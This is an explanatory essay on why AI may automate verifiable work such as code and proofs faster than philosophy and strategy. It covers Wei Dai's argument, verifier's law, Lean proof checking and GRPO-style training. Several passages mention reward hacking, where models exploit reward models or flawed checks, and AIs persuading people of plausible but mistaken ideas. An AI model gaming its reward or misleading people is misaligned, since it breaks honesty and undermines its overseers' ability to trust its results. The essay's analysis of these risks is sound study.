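# Why AI might automate engineering faster than philosophy: the argument from checkable feedback

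## What the argument claims and where it came from

People who make the argument from checkable feedback expect artificial intelligence (AI) to improve quickly at software, mathematics and much of engineering, and slowly at philosophy, ethics and long-range strategy, because work in the first group is easier to check. Suppose an AI system writes a program that sorts lists of names and an essay on whether insects have moral standing, meaning whether it matters for an insect's own sake what people do to it. A set of tests can check the program within a second, but nobody has a test like that for the essay. Two philosophy professors might grade it quite differently, and if they disagree about insects, neither can run a test to settle the matter. If AI does improve this unevenly, humanity could end up with far more powerful technology and hardly better judgement about how to use it.

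Scoring matters because of how developers train these systems. A language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) is first pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing. An automatic procedure adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model until it gets good at predicting how a passage of text continues. Nobody has to judge whether the answers in that writing are right, because the model is trained to predict sound and botched proofs in the same way.

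Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training shifts the model towards what it did in the highest-scoring attempts. The verifier can be a program, a person, or another model. The model learns to produce whatever the verifier scores highly, so it learns the task only if the verifier scores correctly.

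A task is checkable when some procedure available during training can score answers to it reliably. A set of software tests is a decent verifier for programs. Mathematicians have proof checkers such as Lean, a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and checks that each step follows from the earlier ones, regardless of the proof's style. Programs and proofs both have a ground truth, a fact or outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, such as whether a program has sorted a list correctly. The feedback asymmetry is the difference between fields in how much effort and time it takes to score an answer, and in how accurate the score is.

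### The five premises

1. AI models improve fastest at tasks where a verifier can score their attempts cheaply and correctly.
2. Much of engineering has scores like that. Philosophy, ethics and strategy mostly lack them.
3. Neither transfer (getting better at one kind of task through training on another) nor substitute scores, such as grades from experts or from other models, will close the gap in time.
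4. So AI widens the gap between humanity's technology and its wisdom.
5. That gap is dangerous.

The fourth line is meant to follow from the first three. The fifth is a separate claim, and a person can accept the first four and still not be very worried. "Wisdom" is a vague word for a premise, so here it means philosophical and strategic competence, a gloss borrowed from Forethought, a research group that studies how to make a future with advanced AI go well.

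Premise 1 has some support from people who do the training. In the podcast episode *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025), Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of the AI company Anthropic said that the previous year's progress in reinforcement learning had finally proved that a training method could make a model perform as well and as reliably as a human expert, given "the right feedback loop". The conclusive demonstrations at that point came from competitive programming and mathematics, two fields with excellent verifiers. Premise 1 predicts this pattern, and the AI researcher Jason Wei has since named a similar idea "verifier's law". But the pattern would look roughly the same if the companies had simply started with the fields they cared about most, so it doesn't show on its own that scoring is the cause.

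Premise 3 is the one a sympathetic reader is most likely to reject. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog accepts that unverifiable answers are the biggest part of the challenge, but still gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that people already know many things that nobody can directly verify, such as that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe, and an AI could plausibly mimic whatever lets people know such things.

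Someone could agree with all of that and still accept premise 3, because the 60% figure has no date and the premise includes the words "in time". Bentham's Bulldog also thinks AIs will probably get closer to the moral truth than humans do, even if they never reach it. This is compatible with premise 4 as well, because an AI could out-argue every living philosopher and still widen the gap between engineering and philosophy if it did even more for engineering.

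### Dai's early version

The argument owes most to Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency who has written about AI safety for many years. An early version appears in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), from that autumn or not long after. Armstrong had criticised a family of methods in which an AI infers what people want from what they do. He thought such an AI would have to "do moral philosophy exactly as a human would", and do it well, though no one could define what that meant. Dai complained that hardly anyone outside a small circle acknowledged this part of the problem.

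An anonymous user who had worked on the methods replied that few people saw moral philosophy as a separate activity that would gain less from AI than others, and that AI assistants would help with essentially everything. Dai found this worrying. Computers had helped first and most with the activities people understood best in mathematical terms, such as scientific calculation, proof-finding and chess. Dai therefore expected moral philosophy to be among the last fields that AI would help much, because nobody really understands what people are doing when they try to figure out their values, "or even how to recognize a correct solution to this problem".

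That sentence contains two reasons. The claim about understanding fits an era in which programmers had to spell out a method before a computer could follow it. Language models now write fluent prose although nobody has a computational theory of fluent prose, so a lack of understanding can't, at least by itself, be the barrier it once seemed. The claim about recognising a correct solution is as strong as it was, because a developer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can't reward the right ones, which is the argument from checkable feedback in brief.

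Two other people answered Dai in the thread under Armstrong's post. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, granted that AI might affect progress in physical technology and in philosophy differently, but tentatively thought Dai overestimated the effect. Christiano expected philosophical errors to do only modest harm over the next "subjective century" and wanted to treat the issue separately from the problem of controlling AI systems. Vladimir Nesov agreed that the philosophical problems would very likely take far too long to solve beforehand, and suggested designing an AI's values to incorporate later philosophical results, so that the hard thinking could happen after the AI exists.

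### The exchange with Rohin Shah

Wei Dai (February 2019) argued in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. The post lists five ways this could work out. People might solve the important problems in advance. They might solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, and program the solution into an AI. An AI might learn philosophical reasoning from humans. Everyone might agree to halt technology for a long period of reflection. Or AIs might stay corrigible, meaning open to correction by their users, and keep those users safe until enough of them get the philosophy right. Dai thought any of these would be hard to carry out without something going wrong.

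Feedback came up in the comments, not in the post itself, during a long exchange between Dai and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was drafting an opinion on the post for a newsletter. Shah was hopeful about corrigible AI and asked why such an AI couldn't help its overseers solve metaphilosophy. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI built before people had made progress on it probably wouldn't help much, especially compared with how much it would help with technology.

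Shah then noticed an ambiguity. The claim could mean that technological progress will be faster than philosophical progress, or that the gap between them "will grow faster than it would have without AI". Shah called the second the claim that actually matters. Dai soon added that AIs themselves could have a worse ratio of philosophical to technical ability than humans do, if developers put more resources into technical ability because customers want it.

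### Three meanings of "faster"

To distinguish these claims, suppose that progress can be measured in units and that, without AI, technology advances by 4 units a year and philosophy by 1.

| Case | Technology per year | Philosophy per year | Gap grows per year by | Philosophy gained while technology gains 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| AI doubles both | 8 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| AI multiplies technology by 10, philosophy by 2 | 40 | 2 | 38 | 2 |
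| AI multiplies technology by 2, philosophy by 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 30 |

Technology advances faster than philosophy in every row, including the one without AI, and it has done so for the last few centuries. That meaning of "faster" therefore doesn't help the argument.

Shah's preferred reading compares each row with the first. On the most literal version of this reading, doubling both speeds is already bad news, because the gap grows by 6 units a year instead of 3. But philosophy still gains 10 units by the time technology gains 40, just as it would have without the doubling. Someone might still object that governments and courts would have half as long to adapt, though that concern has nothing to do with checkable answers. The feedback argument depends on the third row, in which AI multiplies the speed of technology by more than the speed of philosophy. In that row, philosophy gains only 2 units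 by the time technology gains 40, instead of 10.

The ratio of an AI's technical skill to its philosophical skill affects which row results but doesn't determine it. Suppose a good human researcher scores 60 on a technical test and 30 on a philosophical one, a ratio of 2 to 1, and an AI scores 90 and 30, a ratio of 3 to 1. The AI's higher ratio makes the third row more likely. But if laboratories can run only so many experiments a year, much of that technical skill goes unused, and the result could be the fourth row. An AI scoring 120 and 60 has the same ratio as the human, but it would still produce the third row if its owners set nearly every copy to work on engineering.

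This reveals a gap in the five premises. The first three are about what AI systems can do, so they support a claim about the ratio of skills. Premise 4 is about what happens to technology and wisdom in the world. Getting from the first three to premise 4 requires the further assumption that technical skill turns into technology at least as readily as philosophical skill turns into philosophy. Dai did hold the stronger claim about the world. When Shah asked how things would look if AI didn't exist, Dai replied that moral and philosophical progress would have a better chance of keeping up with science and technology, though Dai would still be "quite concerned".

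Shah guessed that the gap might shrink. Shah reasoned that humans are "just barely" capable of philosophy, since animals can't do it at all, whereas some animals have a little technology. An ability that evolution had only just reached might have more room to improve. Shah described these intuitions as extremely fragile and probably wrong.

### Ground truth and going "off the rails"

Shah wanted Dai to give a reason to expect AI to favour technology. Dai first answered that the obvious way of using machine learning on philosophy looked risky and that nobody had proposed a better one. Shah replied that the same seemed true of most technology. Inventions need experiments in the real world, which produce very little data, and machine learning needs a lot of it. Philosophers have written a great deal, much of it available on the internet. Shah suggested that one could therefore tell a "just-so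 story" in which philosophy is easier to automate.

Dai's answer, which is central to the argument, is that technology has ground truths from experiments and real-world outcomes, plus near-ground truths such as simulation results, while philosophy has no counterpart. Even sparse data of this kind makes it a lot harder for technological progress to go "off the rails", so developers can push machine learning much harder there. Dai also guessed that scientific and engineering papers outnumber philosophical ones by ten to one or more, but this difference is secondary to the argument.

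A few real tests can be enough to guide improvement. A model might propose a thousand battery designs, nearly all of them useless. If a laboratory builds thirty and finds two that hold a charge, the next round starts from two working batteries, however bad the model's reasons for proposing them were. The model might also write a thousand arguments about insects, with readers picking the two they find most convincing as the starting point for the next round. If the readers have a weakness for a certain kind of bad argument, each round selects for it again, and after ten rounds the model may have become very good at producing it. More readers with the same weakness won't help, because the process has no check independent of their judgment, whereas the laboratory's thirty tests show whether a battery works.

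Shah replied to Dai that the point seemed right to the extent that people use machine learning to work "directly" on technology and philosophy. But Shah suspected there was too little data for that, and that the work would have to go through human reasoning instead, as in iterated amplification (in which a person works with many copies of a weak system, and a model is trained to imitate the result, producing a stronger system). In that case, Shah argued, a lack of ground truth would be a reason for pessimism about metaphilosophy but wouldn't favour technology in particular, or at least whether it did would depend on intuitions that are hard to agree on. Developments in code and mathematics have since supported Dai's view. The training that Douglas and Bricken described in 2025 is direct in Shah's sense, because the model attempts the problem and a check scores the attempt. It is less clear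 whether most laboratory science meets Shah's condition.

Shah also drew an analogy with evolution. Developers seemed likely to produce advanced AI much as evolution produced people, by training general systems on a wide range of problems, so the AI should have a roughly human profile of abilities. Dai accepted that this might happen, since humans acquired philosophical ability "for some mysterious reason that we don't understand" and AI might acquire it for the same reason. But Dai thought it risky to rely on this, and Shah called that a strong argument for Dai's position. Dai had a second worry that seems to merit at least as much attention. The lack of a check makes philosophical skill harder to detect as well as harder to train, so without a solution to metaphilosophy, it is unclear how anyone would know whether an AI that appeared good at philosophy was helping people or leading them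 astray.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Dai has kept returning to the subject, at one point comparing AI philosophy with the malformed hands in early AI-generated pictures. By December 2025 the emphasis had moved to time. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, Dai argued that without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades, people probably can't reduce every serious risk to an acceptable level, even leaving aside the risk of AI taking over. For example, treating AI systems ethically may depend on understanding consciousness, and defending against AI-powered manipulation may depend on solving metaphilosophy. This is premise 3, with several decades as a rough figure for "in time".

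Strategy became part of the argument more gradually. In his February 2026 post, *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Dai wrote that high-level strategy shares some of philosophy's difficulties, including "sparse or absent feedback from reality" and a dependence on human evaluations. But he thought it might be significantly easier to train, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and because there is no sharp line between high-level strategy and lower-level strategy, which developers can train more easily. This amends premise 2. A model might start with war games, which have a winner, and progress through many intermediate cases towards fifty-year plans, which don't. Nobody has identified an equally obvious progression for ethics.

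In April 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, spent a week on Forethought's essays about improving the long-run future, which Toby Tremlett (2026) introduced in *Better Futures Highlight Week*. In the discussion, Dai gave the argument its most concise form so far, saying that AI could be worse at philosophy and long-horizon strategy than at other work, partly because training requires either huge amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, and partly because people still don't understand metaphilosophy. Dai added that AIs might get better at producing plausible ideas, and at persuading people of them, than at making real progress. Philosophy would then slow down in absolute terms, to less than the 1 unit a year shown in the table for philosophy without AI.

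Tom Davidson replied with a different ranking. Davidson normally expects AI to speed up philosophy and strategy less than mathematics and coding, but more than science and technology, which have to wait for experiments while philosophy needs only thinking. Davidson conceded that an AI that can't do philosophy properly won't speed it up at all, but said AI systems had seemed pretty good at it so far. Dai has also acknowledged that waiting for experimental results could hold technology back.

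If Davidson is right about the bottleneck, the ground truth that helps correct errors in technology also limits how fast it can advance. Test suites and drug trials both provide ground truth, but a test suite takes seconds and a drug trial takes years. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for software and for engineering that people can simulate well, and weaker for anything they have to build, grow or inject to find out whether it works. For a time, the third row of the table might describe software while the fourth row describes medicine.

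In June 2026 Fin Moorhouse interviewed Dai for Forethought's podcast, and they discussed whether the wisdom of the leading AIs will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. The five premises require only that this lag will happen if developers carry on as they are. Dai's own proposals, from work on metaphilosophy to a long pause, would make little sense if nobody could do anything about it.

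## What makes an answer checkable

Premise 2 sorts whole fields by whether people can check the work in them, so the argument depends on what counts as a check. Checkability is a property of a task together with a procedure for scoring answers to it. The procedure has to be available during training and practical to run on a very large number of attempts. Its scores also have to track the ground truth for any answer the model produces, including odd ones that no person would write. For example, a teacher who reads only the last line of each proof might grade honest students fairly well, but could not grade a model that had learned to write good last lines whether or not the proof is valid.

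In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes problems where a solver can check the answer using only what comes with the problem, such as a coding task with tests, from problems where checking requires privileged information, such as the answer key to a mathematics competition. Developers can train models on both kinds. But open problems have no answer key, so a model trained with answer keys may still produce answers to new questions that nobody can check.

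### Truth, difficulty, agreement and delay

A question can have a true answer that nobody can check. Some exact number of sparrows lived in Paris at noon on 1 March 1850, but nobody will ever find out what it was. A philosopher who believes in objective moral truths can therefore accept premise 2.

Checkable tasks can also be extremely hard. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof with the help of the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, but Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the fastest checker got through the exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and that a separately written one took about 28 minutes on 80. By contrast,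 anyone can invent a new diet in a moment, but researchers would need years to test it.

Expert agreement is different from checkability. Nearly every ethicist would agree that it is wrong to torture someone for fun, but they have no procedure for finding out whether they are all mistaken. Two programmers who disagree about which of their programs is faster can settle it by running both.

Finally, some answers become checkable too late to be useful for training. A forecast about next year can't be scored until the year is over, and training a model requires scores much sooner than that. Developers can get round this by asking about events that have already happened but are too recent to appear in the model's training text. This works much less well for ten-year plans, because outcomes are available only for the plans that people tried.

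### Verifier's law

Jason Wei put the link between checking and training into a rule in July 2025. The "verifier's law" in Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* holds that how easily developers can train AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense:

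- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** a check takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** many checks can run at once.
- **Low noise:** the score follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's phrase "objective truth" covers both agreement about an answer and an independent way to test it. The torture example shows that these are different, since everyone can agree on an answer without having any independent way to test it. The argument from checkable feedback depends on the independent test.

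The harder the task, the less noisy the check has to be. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the check accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Of those 1,000 attempts, the check will accept about 11, and 10 of them will be wrong, so most of the reward goes to mistakes. If the model were right half the time, the same check would accept 500 right answers and about 5 wrong ones.

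People can often make a task more checkable by doing some work in advance. Checking a program by reading it is tedious, but once someone has written a thorough set of tests, anyone can use them to score a thousand programs. How checkable a task is in 2026 therefore depends partly on how much work people have already put into ways of checking it, and its checkability could change.

Wei's main evidence for the law is that most proposed benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence considerably, because if only checkable tasks become benchmarks, solved benchmarks can't show how AI does on other tasks. The word "proportional" is also loose, since nobody has a unit for verifiability. Wei's accompanying forecast is bolder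 and easier to test. Wei expected AI to solve, within a few years, any solvable problem that has all five properties, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve system already worked on problems like that by a clever form of guess-and-check.

A few months later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a similar account in *Verifiability*. He argues that earlier software automated whatever people could specify as a set of rules, while AI automates what people can verify, because a model can practise it. To practise, the model must be able to start again from the beginning and make many attempts, and an automatic process must be able to reward each one. The ability to start again is a useful addition to Wei's list because it distinguishes tasks like chess, where a program can replay an opening a million times, from tasks like carrying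 out a ten-year company plan, which can't be restarted from the first year.

A check can measure something almost perfectly and still be a poor test of what people wanted. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and "amount of time spent watching videos". Watch time is easy to measure, and a developer could train a system to increase it, but watching more videos doesn't necessarily make people better off.

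### Finding an answer and checking it

Sudoku is the usual illustration of the gap between finding an answer and checking it. To check a completed grid, a computer confirms that each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit once, which takes 243 cell readings. A puzzle with 50 blanks can be filled in 9^50 ways, a number with 48 digits. Good solvers rule out nearly all of these without trying them, and computers solve newspaper puzzles easily. But nobody knows a method that stays fast on every puzzle as the grids get bigger.

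Computer scientists describe this gap with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether a Sudoku of any given size has a solution, where the evidence is the completed grid. Everything in P is also in NP, but whether the two classes are the same is an open question. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that the question had been open for 55 years and that most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. If the classes do differ, some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

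John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people draw too general a lesson from this. NP is by definition a collection of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth therefore argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the lesson of P and NP is only that checking is easier than generating among problems where checking is easy. His counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a single word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

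One commenter replied that the problem is "adversarial inputs". It is easy to see that the one-word program halts. The difficulty comes from requiring a checker to be right about every program, including programs written to fool it. Others pointed out that a customer doesn't have to accept such programs. If you ask for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one you receive does, you can send it back and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof.

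Another example from the comments shows the value of such a proof. A semiprime is the product of two primes. Anyone can produce one, but no known method can quickly confirm that a very large number is a semiprime without help. Even checking 8,051 takes a while by hand. If the person who produced it also provides the factors 83 and 97, checking takes little more than one multiplication.

These replies don't fully answer Wentworth's objection, because training itself will push a model towards exploiting any weakness in the check, even if nobody has bad intentions. Some of the things people most want to know are also about whether something is absent. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working. A layperson can see whether the photographs load, but not whether the site has a security flaw. A commenter argued that this is less serious than it sounds,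 because anyone who finds a flaw can demonstrate it by breaking in. Another replied that you can fix every flaw people find and still not know whether any are left.

The replies seem to narrow the objection to cases where nobody knows what evidence to ask for. Lean rejects any proof it can't check step by step, and mathematicians lose little because they know how to write proofs it can check. Nobody knows what a philosopher could attach to an essay on insects to make it checkable in the same way.

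The gap between finding and checking also matters less for training than its fame suggests, because training needs checks that are accurate and take little time and effort in absolute terms. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, as Wei notes, but a computer can do either in an instant, so the task is as checkable as a Sudoku. A scientific paper might take a year to write and a day to review, but that large gap is useless to a developer who would need a million days of expert reviewing. Wentworth makes a related distinction in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He guesses that Paul Christiano's underlying view is that checking is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than that checking is easier than generating. For papers, AI has even reversed the gap. The software researcher Martin Monperrus points out that AI can now generate a full paper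 in minutes, while reviewers spend hours on each submission.

### Eight examples

The grades in this table are rough judgements about the best available check on a single answer.

| Answer | Speed | Cost | Noise | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A completed Sudoku | Under a second | Almost nothing | None | Complete |
| A function with unit tests | Usually seconds | Almost nothing once the tests exist | Low to moderate, because tests miss cases | High for the behaviour tested |
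| A Lean proof | Seconds to hours | Small | Very low | Complete for the formal statement |
| A bridge design | Minutes to days in simulation, decades in use | Moderate in simulation, huge if built | Low for familiar designs, higher for new ones | High for strength, low for beauty |
| A drug's effect | Months to years | Very high | Moderate, because patients vary | High |
| A ten-year business strategy | Ten years | Very high | Very high, because luck and rivals matter | Partial |
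| A one-year forecast | A year, or an instant for a past question | Small | Very high for one forecast, low across many | High if the question is precise |
| A solution to Newcomb's problem | No agreed check | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed |

Unit tests are small programs that run a function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A function could pass a hundred of them and still fail on an input nobody thought to include. A drug trial is far slower, but it much more plausibly measures what people care about. A single ranking from most to least checkable can't show both differences, which is one reason to keep the columns separate.

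One outcome is a noisy check on a forecaster, but many outcomes together can be a good one. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The less accurate forecaster will get the better score 30% of the time, when the event doesn't happen. With a standard scoring rule (the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome), it would take over 300 independent questions of this kind to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. Forecasters can collect that many questions, but a company choosing a strategy for the next decade gets only one outcome. Even if the company does well, nobody can observe how it would have done with a different strategy.

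Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, also lacks a checkable answer, but for a different reason. People disagree about how a rational person should score the options, and no simulation can settle that. In the puzzle, you can take two boxes or only the closed one. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. A simulation could confirm these averages within a second, but people who favour taking both boxes already accept them. They argue that the contents of the closed box are fixed by the time you choose, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one.

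The Lean row describes about as clean a check as serious intellectual work gets, but the software has had faults. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found a short burst of bugs in Lean's core and in other proof checkers that year, partly because AI had become so good at finding them. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone had asked it to.

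A more ordinary danger is that Lean checks the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) includes a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The version looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement, but a mistake that weakened the statement could turn a hard theorem into an easy one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

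People therefore have to do part of the checking. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof within a day, but number theorists had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Volunteers then compiled the code, used two separate tools to confirm it proved that exact statement, and ran several independent checkers. Newer areas lack this preparation. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the parts that matter.

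### Where the line falls within a field

It is harder to check whether a theorem is worth proving than whether its proof is correct. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that "a formal artifact is not worth much if nobody uses it". Besides correct proofs, mathematicians want better concepts, useful generalisations and connections between distant parts of the subject. OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean version left little doubt that the result was correct, but Avigad and colleagues found the written proof mostly incomprehensible. Lean cannot test whether a proof helps anyone understand fluids, or whether a definition is worth having.

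Within a single research project, it can be easier to check individual results than to tell whether they help answer the main question. AI agents in a public effort to settle P versus NP can earn credit by disproving one another's ideas. GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026) explains that each successful check establishes something precise, but that result may be very far from the original question. A thousand verified lemmas could be most of a proof or no help in finding one, and someone has to judge which.

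Engineers make this kind of judgement all the time. A simulation can estimate whether a bridge will carry the traffic a town expects, but it can't determine whether the town should build a bridge or run a ferry, or how much extra safety is worth another ten million pounds. In software, maintainability, meaning how easily people can change a program later, is also hard to check. A tidy program and a tangled one may pass the same tests, and the difference may only become obvious two years later when someone tries to add a feature. Programmers can measure warning signs, such as very long functions or duplicated code, but these are only loosely related to how much trouble the program will cause.

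Philosophy has some tasks that a computer can check. For example, someone might argue that if insects feel pain then they have moral standing, but insects don't feel pain, so they have no moral standing. This argument is invalid because insects might have moral standing for some other reason. A program can show this by checking the four combinations of true and false for "insects feel pain" and "insects have moral standing" and finding one where both premises are true and the conclusion is false, which is a counterexample in the strict sense. Many of the counterexamples that philosophers use are imagined cases, and whether such a case refutes a theory depends on readers sharing a judgement about it, so these are closer to expert agreement than to a proof.

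Impossibility theorems are checkable too. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The method must work for any set of rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, so must the group. The group's ordering of two options must depend only on how voters order those two, and no single voter may always get their way. Lean could check a proof of this like any other, but that wouldn't settle which condition to give up, and most of the argument since Arrow has been about that.

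The difference in checkability is therefore clearer between tasks than between disciplines. If verifier's law holds, an AI might become excellent at finding flaws in philosophers' formal arguments but remain mediocre at judging which software a hospital needs. Premise 2 can still be defended in a weaker form, as the claim that more of the work in engineering is checkable and that the checkable part is worth more by itself. For example, a bridge that stands up is useful even if a ferry would have been slightly better, but showing that an argument about insects is valid settles very little until someone can say whether its premises are true.

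## How models are trained on checkable rewards

Premise 1 rests largely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores the model's attempts. The developer needs only a large stock of questions and a check that can run millions of times, not worked solutions, so a field that has such a check has a big advantage.

### One round of training

The best-known version of the method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. A round of it goes like this:

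1. The model writes several answers to one question. They differ because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random.
2. The check gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the numbers inside the model so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average answers less likely.

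The third step gives each answer a number called its advantage. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines it as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The same sum for other groups of eight gives:

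| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. But if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. (Strictly, the formula then divides zero by zero, so programmers add a tiny number to the denominator.) So a task has to be checkable, and the model has to solve it at least sometimes. If it solves a problem once in ten attempts, about 81% of groups of 16 will contain a success. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 2% will, and nearly all the computation is wasted. Lean can check a proof of an extremely hard theorem, but a model can't learn from those checks if every proof it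 tries is rejected.

Wei's fifth property, continuous reward, helps with this. If eight attempts to pack eleven hexagons all miss the record but some waste less space than others, their rewards will differ and so will their advantages.

The fourth step includes two safeguards against changing the model too much at once. The first is clipping, which means that once an answer's probability has changed by more than a set factor in a round, pushing it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective. The second is a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model. Both are used because a large step based on a handful of attempts can damage a model that took months to train.

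GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. In mathematics, the check usually covers only the final answer. This works tolerably because the answer is a particular number that is hard to guess. It would work far less well for questions that require an explanation.

### From Tülu 3 to DeepSeek-R1

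The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes how a team at the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of open models. Reinforcement learning for chatbots had usually relied on a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. The team replaced it with a function that returned 10 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. About half of their 30,000 questions were grade-school and competition mathematics. The rest were instructions with a constraint that a program could test, such as a word limit. The team used this method, which others had already used to train models on mathematics, as one stage in training a general-purpose model.

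Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains an additional model to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same problem, so it doesn't need the additional model, which is typically about as big as the one being trained.

The gains in *Tülu 3* were modest. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school mathematics, but its average over all the tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on grade-school mathematics. The largest, with 405 billion, improved from 59.9% to 67.3% on competition problems after 46 hours of training on 256 graphics processors. When the team let a model drift too far from its starting point, its average score fell.

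DeepSeek published far more striking results two months later. It applied GRPO to a base model, one that had only been through pretraining, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. During training, its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly wrote "wait" and went back over its work. Its answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, which isn't surprising, since the reward covered only the final answer and a few formatting rules.

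DeepSeek left reward models out of this training because it had found that a model can learn to exploit them during long runs. It did use them to reward general helpfulness in the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, after seeing that more steps could lead to reward hacking. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper predicts that machines will surpass people at whatever "can be effectively evaluated by a verifier". It calls scaling up the method an open challenge for tasks such as writing, where a dependable reward is hard to build. These views, from the group that had just made the method famous, are close to premises 1 and 2.

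Full software engineering tasks also had tests, but the paper reports that running the tests took so long that DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on these tasks. As a result, R1 was not much better at them than the company's previous model.

### The method in 2026

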